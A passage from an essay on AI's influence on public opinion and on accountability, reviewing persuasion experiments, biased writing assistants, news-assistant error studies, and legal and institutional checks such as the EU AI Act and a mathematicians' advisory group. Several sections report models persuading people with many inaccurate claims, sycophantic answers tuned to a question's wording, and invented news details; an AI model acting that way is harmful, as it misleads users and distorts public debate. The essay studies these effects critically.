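The newspaper also quotes reasons for optimism. Alberto Acerbi, an anthropologist at the University of Trento, observes that globalisation has reduced the number of languages while new small cultures keep appearing. Many people already avoid words that make them sound like a chatbot. This helps them avoid familiar phrases, but writers can't avoid a shared plot if they don't know that 300 strangers are using it too. A magazine could detect shared plots by measuring similarity across all its submissions, as the researchers did, and tell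 writers which plots it already has too many of.

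## Whether AI steers public opinion and who answers for it

If readers take their view of a tax or a war from the same few AI systems, a slant in those systems could affect how a country votes, which is more serious than the enjoyment readers lose when they keep meeting the same plot. The influence would also be hard to trace. A litigant can appeal a ruling, and a mathematician who doubts a proof can point to the step that fails, but someone whose opinion of rent control has shifted slightly after a dozen chats and articles has no decision to appeal and may not know their opinion has changed.

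Suppose people ask an assistant 1,000 questions about a plan to close a hospital. It puts the savings first in 700 answers and the longer ambulance journeys first in the other 300. Every answer mentions both, and every statement is true. As with the repeated plots, the slant shows only across all the answers, which the developer can see but the public can't.

AI can influence people's opinions by arguing with them, helping them write, or selecting and summarising their news. The evidence is best for argument, because researchers can randomly assign people to a conversation and measure their opinions before and after.

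### Chatbots that argue

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. They review two studies from December 2025 in which chatbots had larger effects on opinion.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversation raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of that effect remained a month later. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points, perhaps because voters had firmer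 views on Trump than on psychedelics.

The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is much larger, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

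The persuasiveness of AI models depended more on the training developers give them after they have learned to predict text than on their size or on tailoring messages to each person, though the last two are common fears. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, and tailoring added 0.4. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. The most effective instruction told models to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's own moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

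The models' claims were often wrong. The researchers had another model check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by 15.9 points. With those settings, a model made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

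Being false doesn't seem to make a claim more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, agrees in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth, and adds that a system that needs many facts runs out of good ones. If a developer removed the false claims, the model would therefore lose some persuasive power mainly because it would make fewer claims.

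### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled campaigners are more persuasive than chatbots. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a person, without knowing which. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, including four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

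| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation. Their results also improved, but this could be due to chance.

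The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, which limits what the study shows about ordinary campaigning, where a worker with a folder of prepared answers could close some of the gap.

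Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Newspaper readers may be no better at noticing false claims, but a newspaper has an editor who is supposed to check claims before they are published.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. This shows an effect on behaviour as well as survey answers, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice.

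### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI's influence is harder to notice when the software finishes people's sentences than when a chatbot argues with them. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant biased towards one side. Those people were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph supporting that side, and their stated opinions shifted too. Most didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said writing this way felt to people like expressing their own thoughts with some help.

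A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others, published in March 2026, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people (abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons (Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Participants' views moved towards the AI's position by about 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, even if they had not accepted the suggested text (Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

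*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. The on-screen suggestion draws the writer's attention, so she starts by responding to it. If she then rewrites it in her own words and adds an experience of her own, the text feels personal but keeps the assistant's framing. The study did not test whether this causes the change in opinion. Like the two experiments, it used an assistant that researchers had deliberately made one-sided, so this work is much better evidence of what a slanted product could do to its users than of what current products do.

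Writing help can also misrepresent a person whose views haven't changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that readers formed systematically different impressions of the same writers from their own words and from AI-assisted text they had edited and approved. Suppose 400 residents write to a council about a bus lane, and 150 of them use an assistant that turns mild doubts into firm objections. The council would see more opposition than there is, even though every resident approved her own letter. Even a writer who accepts each sentence can't easily tell how strangers will read the whole letter.

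### AI answers about the news

AI assistants that answer questions about current events do part of an editor's job, since they select which facts to mention and which sources to rely on. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the assistants' answers in 14 languages (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

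AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. In 31% the sourcing was missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each of the four assistants supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

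Broadcasters are not neutral judges of these assistants, because they compete with them for audiences. A missing source is also less serious than an invented event. The results describe assistants as they were in 2025, and developers have replaced their models several times since. The EBU and BBC had already noted improvements over an earlier BBC test. Still, this is the broadest test of its kind, and an error rate of one answer in five would be intolerable at a newspaper.

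The test measured errors rather than slant. An assistant that gets dates wrong at random misleads people without pushing them in any one direction. An assistant that adapts to each user may also confirm existing opinions and leave public opinion as a whole unchanged. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published alongside the report lists oversensitivity to the wording of a question, including sycophancy, among the assistants' faults. Someone who asks why a union is holding the city hostage may therefore get a different account of a strike from someone who asks why the drivers are underpaid.

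Fairly few people relied on assistants for news at the time of the test. According to a 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 7% of online news readers and 15% of those under 25 used them for this purpose.

### Why the effects may be smaller outside a study

People who doubt that AI will transform politics point out that the experiments paid participants for their attention. In real campaigns, people can ignore a chatbot, and they also hear from the opposing side. Hackenburg and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the long, factual conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people to join.

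The effects also fade. In September 2026 the researchers who had tested AI against the debaters contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

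A campaign chatbot's effect on average opinion is roughly the share of people who talk to it multiplied by the shift in their opinions that lasts. If a campaign persuades 5% of adults to talk to its chatbot, and the average shift in their opinions is still 1.9 points on a 100-point scale by polling day, average opinion among all adults moves by about 0.1 points. That could matter in a very close race, but a rival's chatbot might cancel out the effect.

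An earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The large British study also found that tailoring adds little, but it found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. It is the stronger evidence on conversation because it had nearly 77,000 participants.

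The sceptics' case is convincing for campaign chatbots but weaker for assistants that people already use every day for other reasons, because those already have an audience. Opposing slants also can't cancel out if most people use the same product. Suppose an assistant that 40% of adults use moves its users' opinion on some issue by one lasting point. The average then moves by 0.4 points, four times as much as in the campaign example, even though the effect on each person is smaller. Nobody has measured whether everyday use has such an effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the change in opinion.

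### Conversations that correct false beliefs

AI persuasion can also bring people closer to the truth. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters say. In the group that received no warning about bias, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Among those who had held it strongly, 34.4% abandoned it completely.

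Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, 28% less than without the warning, and 22.1% of the strong believers abandoned the view. They also wrote more and argued back more. This warning had some effect, while warnings about the biased writing assistant had none, possibly because people in a debate can use a warning to resist the next argument, whereas people writing an essay don't feel that they are in a debate.

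Automated corrections can also fail because people distrust them. Participants in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* expected an AI fact-checker to be right about 70% of the time. This was realistic at the time, but it also gave them an excuse to ignore the fact-checker. Their remaining belief in a false claim after the correction depended strongly on their earlier opinion of the issue.

These experiments are encouraging, but in each one someone decided in advance which belief was false. DiGiuseppe and Robison used the consensus of orthodox economists, which is a reasonable standard for the arithmetic of tax revenue but more debatable for rent control. Costello has since reported that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Whether a conversation corrects or misleads someone therefore depends largely on whoever writes the model's instructions.

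### What the developer, the operator and the user control

The developer has the most control. OpenAI's newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, but its claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often. Ordinary users could not have known this when the new version replaced the old one. A change in tone can also reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that models trained to sound warmer made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when a user stated a false belief. A developer that makes a model warmer to please its customers might leave more of them with false beliefs, even if it doesn't intend to influence anyone's politics.

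To be accountable, the developer would have to explain such choices and face challenges to them. But according to *Playing with the dials of belief*, people outside the major companies can see little of how providers set their models' behaviour, how often they change it or what the overall effects are. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* notes that the broadcasters' report on their test called for AI companies to be held accountable for how their assistants handle news.

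The developer can't answer for everything that others do with a model. In the 2025 study, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, write at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, enough to match the older GPT-4o. A campaign could do the same without asking the company that built the model. It would then be responsible just as it would be for a leaflet it wrote, since it chose the message, the audience and the method.

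An ordinary user who posts an AI assistant's answer under her own name should be responsible for the facts in it, because she could have looked them up. It is harder to hold her responsible for a slant in her thinking that she didn't notice and a warning would not have removed. The same applies to the prominent guest writers whose opinion pieces in American newspapers appeared to be partly AI-written. They are responsible for their arguments, but readers can't tell how much of the opinion came from the software.

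### A reading list and a false headline

Newspapers already have a person who must answer for errors, but this works only if the newspaper accepts the text as its own. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. The invented books had plausible titles and the names of real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer for King Features, had used AI to compile the list and not checked it. King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, sold the supplement containing the list to newspapers. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran it too.

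Nobody at any of these companies had looked up the books before the list went to print, although it would have taken minutes. The paper first said that the supplement was not editorial content and that its newsroom had neither created nor approved it. That was true, but readers had bought a newspaper with the *Sun-Times* name on every page. The paper's owner then apologised, explained what had happened, said that subscribers would not pay for the edition and promised clearer rules for outside material. Buscaglia took the blame publicly, and King Features stopped working with him. Editorial responsibility failed before publication but worked reasonably well afterwards, because readers knew whom to complain to and the publisher eventually accepted that it had to answer for the list.

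It worked less well when the error came from a company that did not regard itself as the publisher. In December 2024 an Apple feature that summarised iPhone notifications showed users a false summary, under the BBC's name, saying that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. It complained to Apple, but it could not correct the summary itself or find out which of its readers had seen it. More false summaries followed, including one that announced the winner of a darts final before it was played. Apple suspended the feature for news apps in January 2025, about five weeks after the complaint.

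In that case Apple alone controlled the text, while the editor, the corrections policy and the reputation for accuracy all belonged to the broadcaster. Apple did eventually respond to the complaint, but the broadcaster was one of the best known in the world and could publicise the problem through its own news service. A local paper with six staff might have waited much longer for a response.

Both errors were easy to prove because it is possible to check whether a book exists. The slant in the answers about the hospital would be much harder to prove. An outside group could send an assistant the same questions every month and count how often each argument comes first, much as the broadcasters counted errors. But real users phrase their questions differently, and some assistants draw on earlier conversations, so the group could not be sure that its answers resembled those the public receives.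 Only the developer holds the records needed to check this.

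## Building accountability into institutions

A judge with ten minutes to read a draft can't see how often the software errs elsewhere in the court, and only an AI assistant's developer can see a slant across thousands of its answers. On the institutional view, the organisation that delegates a task should therefore decide in advance who keeps records, who tests the system, who can overturn a result and who can switch the system off, rather than rest accountability on whoever reads the output last.

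### Lessons from administrative law

Governments faced a similar problem long before computers. A legislature that wants clean air can't work out a safe limit for every pollutant, so it creates an agency to do it. The agency's experts know more than the legislators who appointed them and the judges who review their work, and they may drift from their original purpose, for example by growing too close to an industry. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) argues that the law controlling such agencies is a useful guide to delegating decisions to AI. He is writing about using AI to govern AI, so applying his argument to courts, mathematics and newspapers is an analogy. Carnat makes the link to courts directly in *Automation as Delegation of Power*. She builds on Danielle Citron's 2008 argument that using automated systems in public administration amounts to delegating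 rule-making power, even if nobody calls it that.

Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance. By that standard, telling an AI system to help with small claims would be too vague. Telling it to draft orders in debt claims under £2,000, and to hand back any claim in which the debtor files a defence, gives a court something to check the system against.

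Agencies must also give reasons and keep a record of the evidence. In 1981 the American highway safety agency scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts because it expected manufacturers to fit seatbelts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this was arbitrary, partly because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags. The justices didn't need to be experts on car crashes to notice that the record left out an obvious alternative.

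The agency must give the reasons it actually had, and a justification its lawyers think of later does not count. This rule would cause trouble for a practice in Shenzhen. According to a study that Carnat cites, judges there make an initial decision, a language model generates the reasoning, and the judges revise it. A judge could comply by briefly writing down her own reasons before asking for a draft.

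Finally, agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments. A court planning to use AI in eviction cases could likewise consult tenants' advisers. They might know that many tenants submit photographs of text messages, which the software may read badly.

Caputo admits that administrative law is unsettled and won't fit every problem. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer, and experts still disagree about how far to trust agencies' expertise. He could also make more of a difference between agencies and language models. A legislature can summon an agency's head and a government can dismiss her, but a language model has no such person, so the organisation that uses it has to appoint someone to answer for it.

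### Disclosure, logs and a responsible official

Disclosure gives the affected person a chance to object, but it has to be specific. A general notice that the court uses AI would not have helped the borrower whose payments ChatGPT matched with the bank's ledger, because he needed to know what the software did in his case. Disclosure also relies on people to report their own use of AI. Judges who admit to it can expect criticism, as Xavier Rodriguez found, and newspapers rarely disclose theirs. Even after an honest disclosure, someone else still has to find any errors in the text.

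If a court's system logs each request, the output, the model's version and the judge's changes, an investigator can find problems that nobody disclosed. She can see that a judge opened a six-page draft for forty seconds and signed it unaltered, or that errors became common on the day the supplier installed a new version. But a long viewing time doesn't prove that the judge read the draft. Judges may also reasonably object that a record of their drafts would let administrators watch how they reach decisions. A court could meet much of this objection by sealing the log and opening it only for an appeal or a complaint.

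Logs and disclosures mostly expose the reviewer to blame. To hold the people who chose the software and set the pace accountable, a court needs a named official who answers for the system. Suppose the court that tripled its output to 3,000 drafts had to name the person who approved this without hiring more reviewers. A disciplinary body could question that official before it blamed a judge for a ten-minute review. The official needs the power to slow the system down or refuse a purchase, or she will become a moral crumple zone herself. She also has to hear about failures before she can act on them. The steering group that approves judges' tools in England and Wales has part of this role, though a committee is harder to hold to account than a person.

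### Appeals and random checks

In many appeals, judges consider only whether the first decision was reasonable, so a wrong but plausible decision survives. If a machine shaped that decision, the judges are also deferring to the machine. An appeal to a person who can decide the case afresh avoids this, provided she reads the evidence before seeing the original draft.

Appeals correct only the errors that people contest. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 400 of 10,000 applications, and 50 of those 400 applicants appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds, the other 350 wrongful refusals stand. The agency may take the small number of appeals as a sign that its system works well.

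A court can look for the other errors by picking some finished cases at random and having a second judge decide them without AI and without knowing the first result. Two judges often disagree even when neither uses a machine, so a difference in one case proves little, but an average over many cases can prove more. Suppose that judges with AI award £600 less on average than judges who decide the same cases without it, and that the differences vary from case to case with a standard deviation *s* of £2,000. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the average of *n* cases, is

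*s*/√*n*.

The standard error is about £447 for 20 cases, so a gap of £600 could easily be chance. For 200 cases it is about £141, and chance would almost never produce a gap more than four times that size. No single appeal could have revealed the problem, because each award may look normal by itself.

Random checks are worse at finding rare mistakes. If 45 of 3,000 rulings contain a false citation, a random sample of 100 has about a 22% chance of including none of them. The comparison also won't reveal a prejudice that judges have with or without the software. If a court does find a different result, it should tell the parties, because otherwise it would be withholding evidence that one of them may have wrongly lost.

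### Outside audits and the power to withdraw a tool

Outsiders sometimes find problems that a system's seller and users had no reason to look for, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. An auditor can also compare many courts or products at once. But an audit covers only the version tested, and developers often replace their models within months.

The auditor has to be independent as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes how this went wrong with FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems for testing AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used money from OpenAI to commission the problems from more than 60 mathematicians. It had signed an agreement not to reveal the funding until OpenAI announced its model o3, with a record score on the test, in December 2024. OpenAI had access to much of the material, though it had promised orally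 not to train on it and Epoch was keeping some problems back. The Decoder doesn't think the secrecy made the test itself worse, but outsiders who read the score as an independent result didn't know that OpenAI had funded the test, which they needed to know to judge the score.

If an audit goes badly, somebody must be able to stop using the tool, as Apple eventually did with its false news summaries. Stopping doesn't correct past rulings, so a court also needs logs to identify which ones it should reopen. The court must also still be able to work without the tool. If it has tripled its output and let its clerks go, switching the software off would leave thousands of people waiting. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) similarly argues that refusing automation in general preserves people's control only if they can do something else afterwards.

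### What the EU AI Act requires of courts

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns several of these arrangements into legal duties. The Act classes a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, but not if it just anonymises rulings. It also exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. A provider might claim this exemption for a tool that summarises case files, but if a summary leaves out the one email approving a worker's overtime, that omission can decide his case.

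Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Such rules would have helped the Dutch officials who never learned why a family had a high fraud score. But Article 14 doesn't require a court to measure how many errors its judges catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak defence against it, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

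High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Many appeals take longer than that, so courts should keep their logs until the time for an appeal has passed. Public bodies must assess how a system affects fundamental rights before using it, and a person affected by a decision can ask what part the system played in it.

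Carnat points out that the Act follows the logic of product safety, which comes from private law. A safety inspector asks whether a type of product is acceptable in general, whereas a litigant has a right to an effective remedy in her own case. A system could pass every test and still mislead the judge about a litigant's evidence. Carnat therefore wants to combine the Act's checks before use with remedies afterwards. She also notes that generative systems can do a much wider range of tasks than older software, which makes their risks harder to assess in advance.

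The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts. Until then, European litigants must rely mainly on ordinary procedure, data protection law and any rules their courts adopt.

### Labels on AI-written text

Under Article 50 of the Act, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A website that automatically posts AI-written reports of council meetings must therefore label them, but a newspaper need not if an editor reviews the reports and the paper takes editorial responsibility for them.

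This exception makes sense because it encourages publishers to put someone in charge who will answer for mistakes. Its weakness is that readers can't see how good the review was. An editor may have spent an hour on an unlabelled article, or thirty seconds. A newspaper could require its editors to record what they checked, which would at least help a reader who complained later. Article 50 separately requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect.

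Labelling rules differ elsewhere. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata, which platforms must check. Users can ask the provider for a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider then keeps a record for at least six months. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound, but not text.

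Labelling text as AI-written doesn't necessarily make readers more sceptical. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly affect how much the message changed their views. Labels may matter more for headlines, because readers have less else to judge by. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Labels can therefore make readers doubt accurate news without protecting them from persuasive AI-written arguments.

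The Straits Times placed a summary marked "AI generated" above Siobhan Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, an article about OpenAI's release of mathematics. The label shows that software wrote the summary, but not whether an editor compared it with the article. If every label also named the person responsible, readers would at least know whom to ask.

### The stalled American rules

In August 2025 the American federal judiciary published a draft national rule on AI evidence, Rule 707, for public comment. If a party submitted a machine's output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the reliability standard that applies to expert testimony. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments but leaves courts to decide which instruments qualify.

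By November 2026, officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports concerns about the burden on litigators, disagreement over how to define AI, and a rulemaking process too slow for the technology.

Shelving Rule 707 would not change how judges may use AI, because the draft rule concerns only evidence. Judges' use is covered by interim guidance for the federal courts from July 2025, under which users are to verify AI output and are accountable for their work. Courts can also add their own policies, so a party may have more protection in one courthouse than in another.

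### The mathematicians' advisory group

No law requires a company to explain how its model found a proof. The closest thing to outside supervision is the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Accounts differ on who set it up. Business Standard and *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, credit OpenAI. AGMAI says that OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board, and that they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to create an independent group instead.

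Hairer (2026), one of the nine members, gives more detail in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. OpenAI was responding to an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by then. The members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality, have accepted no limits on what they say in public. OpenAI therefore prompted the group's creation, but the members' first-hand account makes it fairly clear that they founded it.

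More than 600 people replied when the group asked mathematicians for their views. Its advice, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports the group's fear of a two-tier system in which companies outrun everyone else. For results that already exist, the advice depends on whether anybody understands them. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, she should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody does, the company should

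- have a model search for earlier work to cite and rewrite the proof in a readable form,
- promptly place it in a repository that no AI company controls,
- have it formalised as far as possible,
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, and
- report how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

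The company should also pay for the work of understanding the results, and existing non-profit institutions should decide who gets the money. *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post published the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, had already argued for some of this disclosure. It proposes that mathematicians who use AI agents describe the set-up behind a result, as experimental scientists have to.

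OpenAI followed part of this advice when it released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, about two weeks after announcing on 21 September that a model had solved more than 100 open problems. It also partly met the requests for Lean proofs, summaries of the model's reasoning and the number of problems attempted. But it didn't publish the prompts or the time spent on each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. It also didn't name the model (International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). It put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository and said it was still looking for a community-hosted alternative. It has promised to pay for workshops and conferences, but the group wanted others to choose which efforts to support.

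Without the prompts, outsiders can't test OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper needed only one prompt. Engadget quotes Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, as saying that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

The harshest criticism is that OpenAI ignored the group's opening request. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) calls this request the central premise of the advice and accuses the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". The October release is weak evidence that OpenAI ignored the request, because the company had solved at least 100 of the problems before the group published its advice on 29 September. OpenAI departs more clearly from the advice on prompt publication by holding back its Yang–Mills proof while physicists examine it.

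The group hasn't said how well OpenAI complied. In a statement quoted by *Slopocalypse*, another critical blog post, it left that assessment to "the mathematical community". The post objects that the group is in the best position to judge. That seems right for simple questions, such as whether OpenAI published the prompts. Without a public verdict, OpenAI can say that it drew on the group's advice and let readers assume that it complied. Engadget even reported that the group had confirmed the results, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports the group's warning that its participation was not a validation.

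Hairer foresaw both difficulties. He wrote that companies could ignore the group and would try to use its statements for publicity, but he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor standards if they refused to say what better ones would be. The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi replied below the post that if the companies had been interested in meeting academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to help. By the end of October, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting felt that the companies were not keeping their promises of transparency, according to Hindustan Times.

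Mathematicians disagree about how to gain more influence. AHM, which reportedly has 752 members, urges them to stop working with OpenAI. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard that month recommended long-term partnerships with companies and governments, guided by the mathematical community (Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026)). A boycott would deprive a company of expert advice and endorsements, but the company would still have its model. A partnership could give mathematicians access to prompts and records, provided they make that access a condition of their help.

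### The three fields compared

The table shows how far each field has these mechanisms at present.

| Mechanism | Courts | Mathematics | News and other culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Often left to the judge | Professional norm; companies disclose selectively | EU duty for some text, with an exception for editorial responsibility |
| Stored logs | EU duty from December 2027 | Lean code is often public; developers hold prompts and agents' messages | Publishers can keep drafts; developers hold assistants' answers |
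| Named responsible person | The judge, but seldom whoever chose the tool | The author; unclear if nobody understands the proof | The editor or publisher; unclear for AI assistants |
| Fresh decision after a challenge | Available in some appeals | Anyone can recheck a published proof | Corrections, but only for errors that someone can identify |
| Random repeats without AI | Mostly limited to research | Little need after a Lean check, but useful for judging explanations | An editor could select some stories or songs without AI |
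| Outside audit | Possible where courts release data | Strong for public code, weak for how a model found a proof | Broadcasters test assistants, without access to users' real conversations |
| Power to withdraw | Courts can ban a tool but may need to reopen cases | Authors can withdraw papers | Publishers and platforms can drop a feature, but readers may already believe the error |

Mathematics has the strongest check on the result and one of the weakest on how it was produced. In court, a party can often find out which judge, clerk and procedure produced a ruling but can't prove that the ruling is correct. In news and culture, both checks are weak once the text comes from an assistant that no publisher controls.

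### Cost, paper compliance and reliance on developers

All this costs money, and courts often adopt AI because they have too little. Suppose the software saves an hour on each of 3,000 cases a year. If a judge needs five hours to decide a case again, checking 200 random cases takes 1,000 hours, a third of the time saved. A court with 300 cases a year would save only 300 hours, less than the same check would take. Small courts that use the same tool could share a check. They could also have another AI system look for errors first, though this would not make anyone else accountable for the decisions.

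The cost also gives institutions a reason to comply only on paper. A court can store logs that nobody opens and appoint a responsible official who never refuses anything. Yao argues that even a real right of appeal can lose its value if people no longer learn how to use reasons and challenge a decision. An applicant may get a clear explanation of why she lost but find nobody who can tell her why the rule is framed that way. Yao calls this loss "capacity dissolution" and warns that it can happen while the quality of the output improves. He makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this occurs. An institution could look for it by publishing how many people appealed, how many succeeded and how many planted errors its reviewers found. An outside auditor would have good reason to sample an agency's decisions if it had made thousands and never reversed one.

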